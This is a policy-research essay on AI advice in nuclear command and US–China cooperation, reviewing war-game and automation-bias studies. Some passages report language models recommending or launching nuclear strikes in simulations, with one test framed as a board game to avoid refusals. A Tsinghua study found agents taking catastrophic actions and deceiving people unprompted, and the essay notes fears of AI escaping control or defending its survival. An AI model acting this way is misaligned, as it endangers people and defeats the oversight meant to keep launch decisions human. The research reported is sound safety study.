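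These results are weaker evidence about a real crisis than the percentages suggest. On each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had chosen the more severe action, and a large enough lead ended the game, so escalating was often the way to win and conceding meant losing territory. The models also played leaders who had no officials or generals to argue with them, and 21 games are too few to estimate rates precisely.

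Payne's earlier work shows how much the results depend on the set-up. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), he gave models geopolitical problems framed as possible gains or losses, with options to negotiate, match the opponent or escalate. The models escalated in only 1 of more than 700 decisions. Neither that figure nor the 95% is a general measure of how readily AI would start a nuclear war.

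The 95% figure also caused confusion because it describes two different results. The paper gives it both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used it for threats. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argued that the fear of AI launching weapons was distracting researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats. Payne would probably agree in part. He told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody was giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos," but that such models were already advising human strategists.

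### Asking the same question again

The result of a war game depends on a model's tendencies, its opponent's moves and luck. To isolate the model's tendencies, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put single multiple-choice questions to eight American and Chinese models. The researchers, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether extra sentences stressed a threat to national survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike. They repeated each prompt five times, with the answer options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

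In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time but recommended threatening nuclear force far more often. Threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Chinese developers made both the least escalatory model, ERNIE, and the most escalatory, GLM, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how escalatory its model is.

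The country being advised affected the rate more than the added sentences did. Averaged across models, the rate was 31% for advice to North Korea and 10% for advice to the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies. In a smaller sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

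The models were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, and three officers each ask it the same question once, there is about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one of them gets that recommendation. The officers might notice the inconsistency if they compared answers, but an officer working alone would see only one confident recommendation.

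Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. The models could not ask for more information, consult an ally or propose a conditional deal, as a real adviser might. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option to a small sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time.

All the prompts were in English, and the choice of language may matter a great deal. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models for the same decision in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times for each combination of model, language and situation. The model advised a country that could destroy a rival without risk of retaliation. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of English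 runs and no Japanese runs.

The language of the reasoning had more effect than the language of the prompt. Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English about an English prompt, even though its side was winning. It launched in 37% when told to reason in Japanese about the same prompt. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

The launch rates mean little, because Touchent designed the game so that launching always won. He also presented it as an academic board game, since several models refuse direct questions about nuclear strikes. The change between languages is harder to dismiss, but he did not test Chinese, so it is unknown whether American and Chinese officers who gave the same model the same facts in their own languages would get the same advice.

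### When people follow the machine

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied whether people act on advice, including bad advice, in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including city residents in China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied the adviser, how thoroughly it had supposedly been tested, and whether its advice was right.

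Overreliance on AI was greatest among people who knew a little about it, not those who knew the least, and it leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make an officer too trusting of AI.

Officers may also differ from the public because of their training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample.

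The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality than the public did, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as well tested.

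Some of the cadets' advantage may come from skill at identifying aircraft rather than judgment about AI. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, against 52% for the public, and someone who knows the answer has less reason to accept a bad suggestion. The researchers adjusted for this but could not prove that military training caused the difference. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI changed rapidly in between.

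The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups kept their answer despite correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues could not tell whether these participants distrusted the AI or were just sure of themselves.

The bigger problem for nuclear command is that the researchers measured deference only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. In the harder rounds, one feature of the aircraft was hidden, so nobody could know whether the advice was right. A president who receives a missile warning is more like a participant in the harder rounds. The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when a system stays silent, as they might if warning software missed a real attack.

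Even the cadets' lower rate could be too high for a nuclear warning system. The earlier false-alarm example had about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. At the cadets' rate of 8.3%, officers would wrongly accept 83 of them, compared with 182 at the public's rate. If two officers had to agree and their mistakes were independent, they would accept about 7 at the cadets' rate. Nobody knows the real rates, and the officers' mistakes might not be independent.

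Researchers could make experiments more like real nuclear decisions without using secret data. They could invent a missile warning, give officers incomplete evidence and a time limit, and vary whether the AI's assessment is right. Participants still would not feel responsible for millions of lives, and it is hard to predict whether feeling that responsibility would make them more careful or more dependent on the AI.

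### Chinese research and the lack of joint studies

Chinese researchers have also published such experiments. In *Nuclear Deployed*, a Tsinghua University study, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models acting as autonomous agents. The scenarios involved chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and made helpfulness conflict with a model's training to be harmless and honest. The researchers used simulations because real data on such decisions are confidential.

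In the study by Xu and colleagues, AI agents sometimes took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being deliberately prompted to, and better reasoning often increased the risk. Like Rivera's team, they studied agents that act on their own, so the results bear more on launch authority than on decision support. They published the study at a leading international conference on language technology, so Chinese academics can evidently discuss AI and nuclear weapons in public, at least when no real Chinese system is involved.

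None of these experiments was a joint project between American and Chinese institutions. The closest is the study by Horowitz and Kahn, in which American researchers surveyed people in China. Joint work does exist on AI governance, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that it has intensified even though the two governments are not coordinating regulation or standards. In March 2026, for example, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for advanced AI.

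Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* lends some support to extending such work to military questions, since it calls for scholars and retired officers to keep discussing risk assessment and crisis decision-making. Running the published nuclear questions in both English and Chinese would be an easy first project. Repeating the aircraft task with cadets from both countries would be harder, because each military would have to let a rival's researchers learn something about how its future officers think. The countries could run the task separately and exchange only the overall results.

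### What researchers can study openly

Some questions about military AI need no secret information, while an answer to others would help an enemy attack:

| Subject | Open to study? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How people respond to machine advice | Yes | Volunteers and invented tasks can stand in for officers and real warnings |
| How commercial models behave in simulations | Yes | Anyone with access to the models can repeat the test |
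| Test methods | Yes | A method shows how to look for errors without revealing which ones a country's system makes |
| Definitions, such as that of human control | Yes | A promise reassures a rival only if the rival knows what it means |
| Warning data | No | They would show which launches the sensors miss and how to fake an attack |
| The architecture of command systems | Only in outline | Details would show an attacker which links to cut |
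| Nuclear doctrine | Only declared policy | Target lists and launch procedures would help an enemy plan a first strike |

Work on definitions is already under way, and unofficial US–China talks have continued to cover terminology, according to Tsinghua CISS.

Sharing research materials has also helped researchers improve the tests. Rivera's team released its data and code, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the team's design to study whether models take military actions that are illegal or morally harmful. Payne and Jensen's team published their materials as well. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that refusing to use AI simulations would leave nuclear strategists with less evidence and smaller samples.

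Public experiments cannot certify a real command system. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently once an organization adds its own instructions, documents and tools. Only the armed forces can test that version, but they could use the public methods and keep the results secret. Washington and Beijing could then tell each other which tests they run, much as Kahl proposed for principles of testing, but neither could check that the other had run them or fixed the problems it found.

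Publishing the results carries some risk, because an enemy able to insert text into a model's input could learn from these studies which sentences make nuclear threats more likely. But the enemy could learn the same thing by experimenting with a commercial model, and without the published studies, military users would not know to look for such sentences.

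## Why the lists differ and what the 2024 statement changed

Several teams have studied AI advice in nuclear decisions without access to secret information, so scientists who leave the subject off their lists must have a reason other than lack of access. There are five plausible reasons. They may be writing research agendas, where a political demand would be out of place. They may lack the expertise, or have employers who would dislike the subject. Secrecy may deter them from joint work even on unclassified questions. They may be following governments and the UN, which often handle civilian and military AI separately. Or they may worry more about AI systems acting on their own than about how governments will use them.

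No single explanation fits every document. Contributors' expertise fits the most, but it cannot explain why some of the same people left military AI out of one text and supported another that names it. The texts' differing purposes explain that better.

| Explanation | Fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the document | Singapore Consensus, Global Call, Rome Declaration, Brookings–Tsinghua proposals | IDAIS statements, World Internet Conference report, Siddiqui and colleagues |
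| Expertise and employers | Singapore Consensus, international reports, Rome Declaration, Brookings–Tsinghua proposals | Global Call, and Fu Ying's signatures on IDAIS statements |
| Secrecy | Kahl's offer to exchange test principles but not code | International reports, which cover biological weapons, and any promise about launch |
| Separate civilian and military channels | International reports, UN panel, Singapore Consensus | IDAIS statements, World Internet Conference report |
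| View of the main danger | IDAIS statements | Global Call and Brookings–Tsinghua proposals, which name both dangers |

### Research agendas and political demands

If a list's purpose matters most, we would expect the same people to leave nuclear command out when they set research priorities and name it when they make demands. Seven of the 14 steering committee members of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* did roughly that, as they are also featured signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They are Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT.

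A signatory may never have read the campaign's examples, so the campaign's organizers are a better test. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of its two lead organizers, also co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, which covers only technical AI safety and governance. Five months after that paper appeared, he helped launch the campaign, whose first example of an unacceptable use is nuclear command. The other lead organizer, Niki Iliadis, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

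Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a shared goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. This distinction helps explain why the lists differ. Promising to keep nuclear launch under human control requires only coordination, since neither country has to show the other anything. But a research agenda encourages collaboration, and collaborating on nuclear command could put engineers from rival states in the same laboratory.

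The IDAIS statements are the main exception. Their signatories asked governments for prohibitions, a request as political as any in the Global Call, but left out nuclear launch. The World Internet Conference's report also recommends joint action by governments while excluding military AI. The international safety reports survey evidence rather than set research agendas or make demands, and such a survey could cover military AI as easily as cyberattacks.

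### Who wrote the lists and who employs them

Brookings describes the members of its dialogue with Tsinghua as "national security technology experts." The contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus mostly work for universities, AI companies, government safety institutes and nonprofits, and none lists an armed force or defense ministry as an employer. People tend to name the risks they know, which probably explains much of the difference between the lists.

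But the Singapore group could have found the expertise. Besides Chris Meserole, who belongs to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the contributors included Elham Tabassi of Brookings and Neil Davison of the HD Centre, which mediates in armed conflicts. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and several of its staff worked on the document. The institute had already published a briefing on AI in the nuclear domain (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The briefing came from the Normandy P5 Initiative, a project the institute helped fund, in which experts from the five main nuclear powers discussed AI in nuclear command.

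Employers could also have discouraged the subject. Contributors to the Singapore document work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Huawei and Alibaba, among others. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* cites news reports that OpenAI deleted a ban on military uses of ChatGPT and that Google dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons. An employee of either company might hesitate to criticize a possible military customer.

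According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, more than a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in early 2026 asking their companies to keep the limits that Anthropic had refused to remove from its Pentagon contract. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the Global Call. There is less evidence about employees of Chinese companies. The developer Z.ai signed the Global Call as an organization, but no one from Huawei or Alibaba is among the featured signatories.

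### Secrecy and rules on research partners

Secrecy limits what rivals can do about nuclear command more than it limits their ability to discuss it. At FAS workshops in 2025, participants broadly agreed that AI was already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing. They expected it to spread gradually, often into low-risk work such as logistics and predicting equipment repairs. A separate discussion with two academic experts covered China's approach. These discussions were too general to help an attacker, but they would have given scientists enough detail to choose research topics.

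Rules about research partners may be a bigger obstacle. Bucknall and colleagues explain that national guidance typically tells academics to check whether a foreign collaborator has military links or is on a sanctions list, and academics may also have to check whether export controls cover the work. A joint US–Chinese project on nuclear command would immediately raise concerns. That is a good reason to leave the topic out of a shared research agenda, but it would not prevent anyone from agreeing to a sentence against letting machines launch nuclear weapons.

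### Civilian and military channels

The government bodies in Singapore were civilian. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecommunications and media, supplied four of the seven secretariat members for the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Other contributors came from India's electronics and IT ministry, the EU AI Office, and the AI institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea. Officials from such bodies rarely have authority to discuss nuclear weapons, and they might have found it awkward to endorse a document that covered the subject.

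The same division fits the international reports, which left military AI to "other fora," and the UN scientific panel, whose mandate excludes it. The division also causes problems for people who want to combine the subjects. The organizers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines suggest that the UN panel could publish a brief on clear and verifiable red lines, but the panel's mandate would prevent it from covering the campaign's first two examples, nuclear command and lethal autonomous weapons.

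China is a difficult case for this explanation. Reuters reported that its Foreign Ministry assigns AI and nuclear weapons to the same arms-control department, so one would expect Chinese texts to combine them. Some do, including Beijing's main readout from Lima and Jiang's proposals. But the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing, excluded military AI. Separate channels also cannot explain the IDAIS statements, because that series is private and not bound by any government mandate.

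### What the authors fear most

The IDAIS scientists met to discuss AI that might deceive people, copy itself or escape control. If they expected such systems within a few years, they could reasonably have considered missile-warning software a smaller problem, or at least one for others to handle. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* shows the same priorities. Its introduction mentions military operations as a source of risk, but the analysis focuses on the most advanced AI and leaves military applications to future work. It quotes a Chinese expert who fears AI that harms people to defend its "right to survive."

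Security experts share some of these fears. After his military proposals, Kahl asks the two countries to explore cooperating to guard against a loss of control over frontier models and to ensure that any superintelligence remains under human control. The scientists also list many harmful uses of AI, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sorting risks by whether they come from how a system behaves or how a person uses it therefore does not separate the lists well.

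Whose use of AI the documents address may matter more. Criminals, terrorists and reckless companies appear throughout the scientists' documents, while governments appear mainly as those who will solve the problem. Rivals can easily agree about threats from a third party. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, recommend government talks on keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, whom both countries have reason to fear. Officials in Washington and Beijing would find it harder to welcome a list that identified their own armed forces as a danger.

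This explanation risks being circular, because "states using AI in war" is close to a definition of military AI. It is informative only if the authors avoided the subject to keep governments cooperative, and there is no published account of them doing so.

### How a method can decide the list

Nuclear command is absent from the results of Siddiqui and colleagues for a different reason. The rules they used to collect and sort documents made its absence almost certain, even though they set out to find topics for US–China dialogue, mentioned the nuclear agreement in their background section, and cited Cold War cooperation on nuclear safety as evidence that rivals can work together.

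The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. Sixteen came from companies and most of the rest from governments. The researchers read each document line by line, extracted 430 passages and labeled them by type of risk or method of governance. They rated how much the two countries overlapped on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant that there were important differences, and "weak" meant that the two sides mostly understood or stressed the issue differently. The only risks with strong overlap were limited transparency and poor reliability.

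Several rules worked against nuclear command:

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Collect documents in April 2024 | The Lima statement did not exist yet |
| Exclude international declarations | The 2022 US–British–French paper and the 2023 Political Declaration were ineligible |
| Start in 2023, with some exceptions | The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 was too early |
| Include company documents | More than a third of the collection came from organizations with no authority over nuclear weapons |
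| Use eight categories of risk | None was for military use |

The category closest to nuclear command was "dangerous capabilities," which includes helping someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A rule about who may order a launch would not fit there. The category also combined different concerns. A Chinese research institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, which it grouped with gambling and pornography as illegal content, while Biden's 2023 executive order treated help with chemical weapons as a national security threat.

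Siddiqui and colleagues had a sensible reason for leaving out international declarations. They wanted to know what each country tells its own people, which may be more sincere than what it tells foreigners. They also warn that common ground is not necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable. Governments say little at home about nuclear command, for example, but a mistake there could be catastrophic.

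Including declarations would have made little difference in April 2024. The United States had promised human control of nuclear decisions in several international texts, but China had not, so the overlap would probably have been weak. By the end of that year, a search that included declarations would have found that both presidents had endorsed nearly identical sentences. Either the collection date or the exclusion of declarations would have been enough to keep that agreement out of the results.

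The choice of documents also affected which topics the lists included. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and the analysis relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. A list made today by the same rules might differ even on civilian topics.

*US-China perspectives* had a similar filter. It searched for Chinese statements using the Chinese term for general artificial intelligence, then added related words such as "existential risk" and "alignment." This search would be much more likely to find statements by computer scientists about self-replication than statements by military officers about false alarms.

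### Lists from before and after the statement

The Lima statement might have led scientists to include military topics in their later lists, allowed them to leave those topics to governments, or mainly given security experts a precedent to cite in theirs.

The fairest comparison follows the same series of meetings over time. The Normandy P5 experts, whose work the Future of Life Institute supported, are useful here because they were already focusing on AI in nuclear command. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* describes one of their meetings, held two weeks after the Lima statement.

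| Series | Before November 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statements | No military item | No military item in the summary of the 2025 statement |
| International AI safety reports | Military AI out of scope | Out of scope in 2025, no military chapter in 2026 |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Weapons, but not nuclear command, in the 2020 essays | Both, in 2025 and 2026 |
| Normandy P5 Initiative | AI in nuclear command | AI in nuclear command |

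Neither of the scientists' series added a military subject, which is fairly strong evidence against the first claim. Newer texts fit the claim better. The organizers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite the US–China agreement to justify their nuclear example and as evidence that red lines are possible. Without the agreement, they might have listed a different example first.

They also list lethal autonomous weapons, though, which the statement did not cover. AI researchers had their own reasons to care about such weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who wanted to ban the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement. The Nobel assemblies in Chicago and Rome are weak evidence too, since their purpose was to prevent nuclear war.

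Scientists were already leaving the subject out in 2023, and Bengio's group referred military applications to "other fora" in May 2024, six months before the Lima statement. The statement is therefore unlikely to explain why they began leaving the subject to governments, though it might have made them more comfortable doing so. Bucknall and colleagues describe it too broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command, and anyone who believed that description would think governments had largely dealt with the problem.

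Siddiqui was a lead author of that paper, but his study with Ibrahim and others correctly describes the agreement as covering only decisions about nuclear weapons. Researchers who knew the statement's wording had less reason to think the matter settled. None of the scientists' documents discussed here cites the statement as its reason for omitting military AI.

There is much better evidence that security experts used the 2024 statement as a precedent. Participants at the Normandy meeting "discussed how to make this agreement work," according to the Strategic Foresight Group. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024), published less than three weeks after Lima, begins with the statement and the earlier promise by France, Britain and the United States, then argues for measures beyond keeping a human in the loop. The following March, SIPRI (2025) found that existing initiatives had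 focused mainly on human control of nuclear decisions. It wanted governments to discuss exactly how much control they required and to set clear red lines.

The Brookings–Tsinghua contributors used the statement in different ways. Kahl wanted to "supplement" it with a pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command. Xiao Qian called it a valuable precedent and drew the more general lesson that security rivalry need not prevent agreement on questions of survival. She proposed no further nuclear measures and preferred practical exchanges on less sensitive subjects, such as AI safety principles and best practices. She cited Bengio's international report as a guide to the risks.

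Nuclear command was on security experts' agendas well before Lima. In November 2023, several told Breaking Defense that it was an ideal subject for US–China talks. After Lima, they no longer had to persuade Beijing to accept a principle and could instead ask both governments to define or extend one that Xi had already accepted.

The Lima statement did not settle what human control means. Sun, in the same exchange as Kahl and Xiao, wrote that nuclear command must keep a human either "in" or "on" the loop. The Lima sentence might allow a human "on" the loop, who has only a veto, though many readers would assume it requires more.

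### What the dates cannot show

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The full international report appeared only about two months after the statement, so its 96 experts had probably already settled its scope when the statement came out. The 2026 edition is a better test because there was more than a year to reconsider the scope. IDAIS has published only one statement since Lima. The Brookings–Tsinghua group discusses far more than it publishes, so it may already have discussed a subject in private before that subject first appeared in its publications.

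Other events in the same period could also have changed the lists. Language models improved quickly, armed forces began using them in war, and China continued to expand its nuclear arsenal. Any of these could have led Kahl or Jiang to make the same proposals about nuclear command even if Biden and Xi had never met. They would have had a weaker precedent, though, because China had not joined the 2022 promise.

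The experts may also have influenced the statement. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of discussions in the think tank's own dialogue with Tsinghua laid the groundwork for it. If so, the experts later cited a precedent they had helped create. This is possible, since former officials took part and most meetings were private. However, the published essays from the first three rounds do not mention nuclear command, and Brookings has an obvious interest in claiming credit. Sullivan credits government negotiators.

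Drafts and meeting agendas would be better evidence than publication dates. If the IDAIS scientists in Shanghai had considered a sentence on nuclear launch and dropped it because the presidents had already addressed the subject, that would support the second claim. If nobody had raised the subject, that would suggest the statement made no difference to them.

### The case for putting nuclear command first

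The simplest argument is that neither country wants a mistake by either side's machines to start a nuclear war. Before the Woodside summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense that China had shown interest in discussing rules for AI and that the White House wanted to limit AI's role in nuclear command. Three years later, Lonergan still treated nuclear decisions as the main military concern about AI that the two governments share.

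One reply is that the United States and China have already reached the easy agreement. McGuire thinks nuclear launch may be the only military capability where both would give up AI's advantages, so putting it first could spend diplomats' time on a promise the two countries have already made. This is a fair objection to repeating the Lima statement. It applies less to measures such as agreed definitions or shared principles for testing, which would not require either country to give up AI.

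Past arms control agreements are another argument. Kahl points out that Washington and Moscow cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and limited their own arsenals even at the height of the Cold War. The organizers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines also cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the later Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 metric tons of declared weapons.

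Inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile, but they have no similar way to measure software that may have copies elsewhere. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer comparison because laboratories, like AI, also have civilian uses, and it has no inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons. Cold War experience is therefore more useful for hotlines, notifications and safety devices than for counting or banning AI systems.

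When Perry World House started a project on AI and nuclear risk in November 2026, the project's founders made a more ambitious argument, that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons together might have more potential than agreements on other AI or nuclear subjects. They pointed to the poor state of ordinary nuclear diplomacy. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February 2026 with no successor, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference had failed to agree on a final document. The Cold War approach also assumed two superpowers, whereas negotiators would now have to deal with three. Meanwhile, concern about AI was producing new talks and had already led to some modest progress on nuclear risk.

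The Lima statement supports their view. In the year before it, China had not taken up American proposals at separate talks on nuclear weapons, yet it accepted a sentence about nuclear weapons in a discussion of AI. This is only one case, and the statement required little of either country, but it suggests that China may find some nuclear subjects easier to discuss as part of talks on another topic.

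Perry World House also responds to the objection that AI changes too fast for agreements. It argues that armed forces need years to build new technology into their training and routines, so an agreement could keep up with military use even if it could not keep up with research. This is probably true of missile-warning systems, but it is less convincing for commercial language models, which officers can start using almost as soon as they have the software and which may change several times while negotiators discuss a single text.

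The private sector's role may make agreements more temporary, but Perry World House also sees an advantage in it. Companies have published some of their standards and testing practices, so governments could refer to those without revealing a classified program. For example, the two countries could agree to check whether a model gives the same advice when someone rewords the question.

The biggest doubt about the argument is that a combined subject may have the problems of both fields. Nuclear command is among a state's most closely held secrets and AI software is among the hardest things to inspect, so verification is harder than it would be for either missiles or commercial models. The argument works best for steps that help even without verification.

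### The case for leaving it out

Scientists can defend the omission as a way to protect open collaboration. American and Chinese researchers often publish together, and they can do so partly because most governments don't treat their work as military. Bucknall and colleagues note that safeguards that seem sufficient for an ordinary technology may not be enough once governments see it as a matter of national security, and give nuclear research as one example. If AI safety followed the same path, a Chinese engineer might need permission to attend a meeting in Singapore, and an American university might advise its staff not to go.

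The danger is real, but the evidence so far does not suggest that naming the subject in a separate document causes it. Seven members of the Singapore steering committee signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and Chinese and American contributors still produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus together. The test is imperfect because nuclear command appears only in the Call's Q&A, not in the letter they signed, and some may have signed after the Singapore meeting. A research program on missile warning would be much more provocative than either document.

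Silence about military AI may not protect researchers. The title *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* presents good regulation of military AI as a way to protect research. Armed forces already use general-purpose models, so governments may restrict research on them whether or not scientists write about war. Scientists who had stayed silent would then have less influence over the restrictions.

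Another defense of leaving out nuclear command is that AI safety experts are scarce and should work where they know most. They can test models for deception or help prevent biological misuse, while security experts work on nuclear command. Many results will be useful to both groups. This division of labor makes sense for a research agenda, which would lose focus if it also covered missile forces.

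But it works only if the two groups share what they know. SIPRI wants governments to specify the degree of human control that nuclear decisions require, which depends partly on how well people can detect a machine's mistakes. Sun suggests keeping records of cases where a military AI system's decision differed greatly from what people expected. Diplomats would need engineers to tell them which differences matter. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly call for a consensus on levels of autonomy for weapons, which seem hard to define without AI researchers.

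The Singapore scientists could meet most of this need without taking a position on nuclear policy, by adding a few questions about human oversight under time pressure that can be studied with invented data. The IDAIS scientists have a weaker case for leaving the subject out, because they were already asking governments for red lines. They could have added a sentence against letting a machine order a nuclear launch in very little time and without a joint project, and by the Shanghai meeting both presidents had endorsed the principle behind it.
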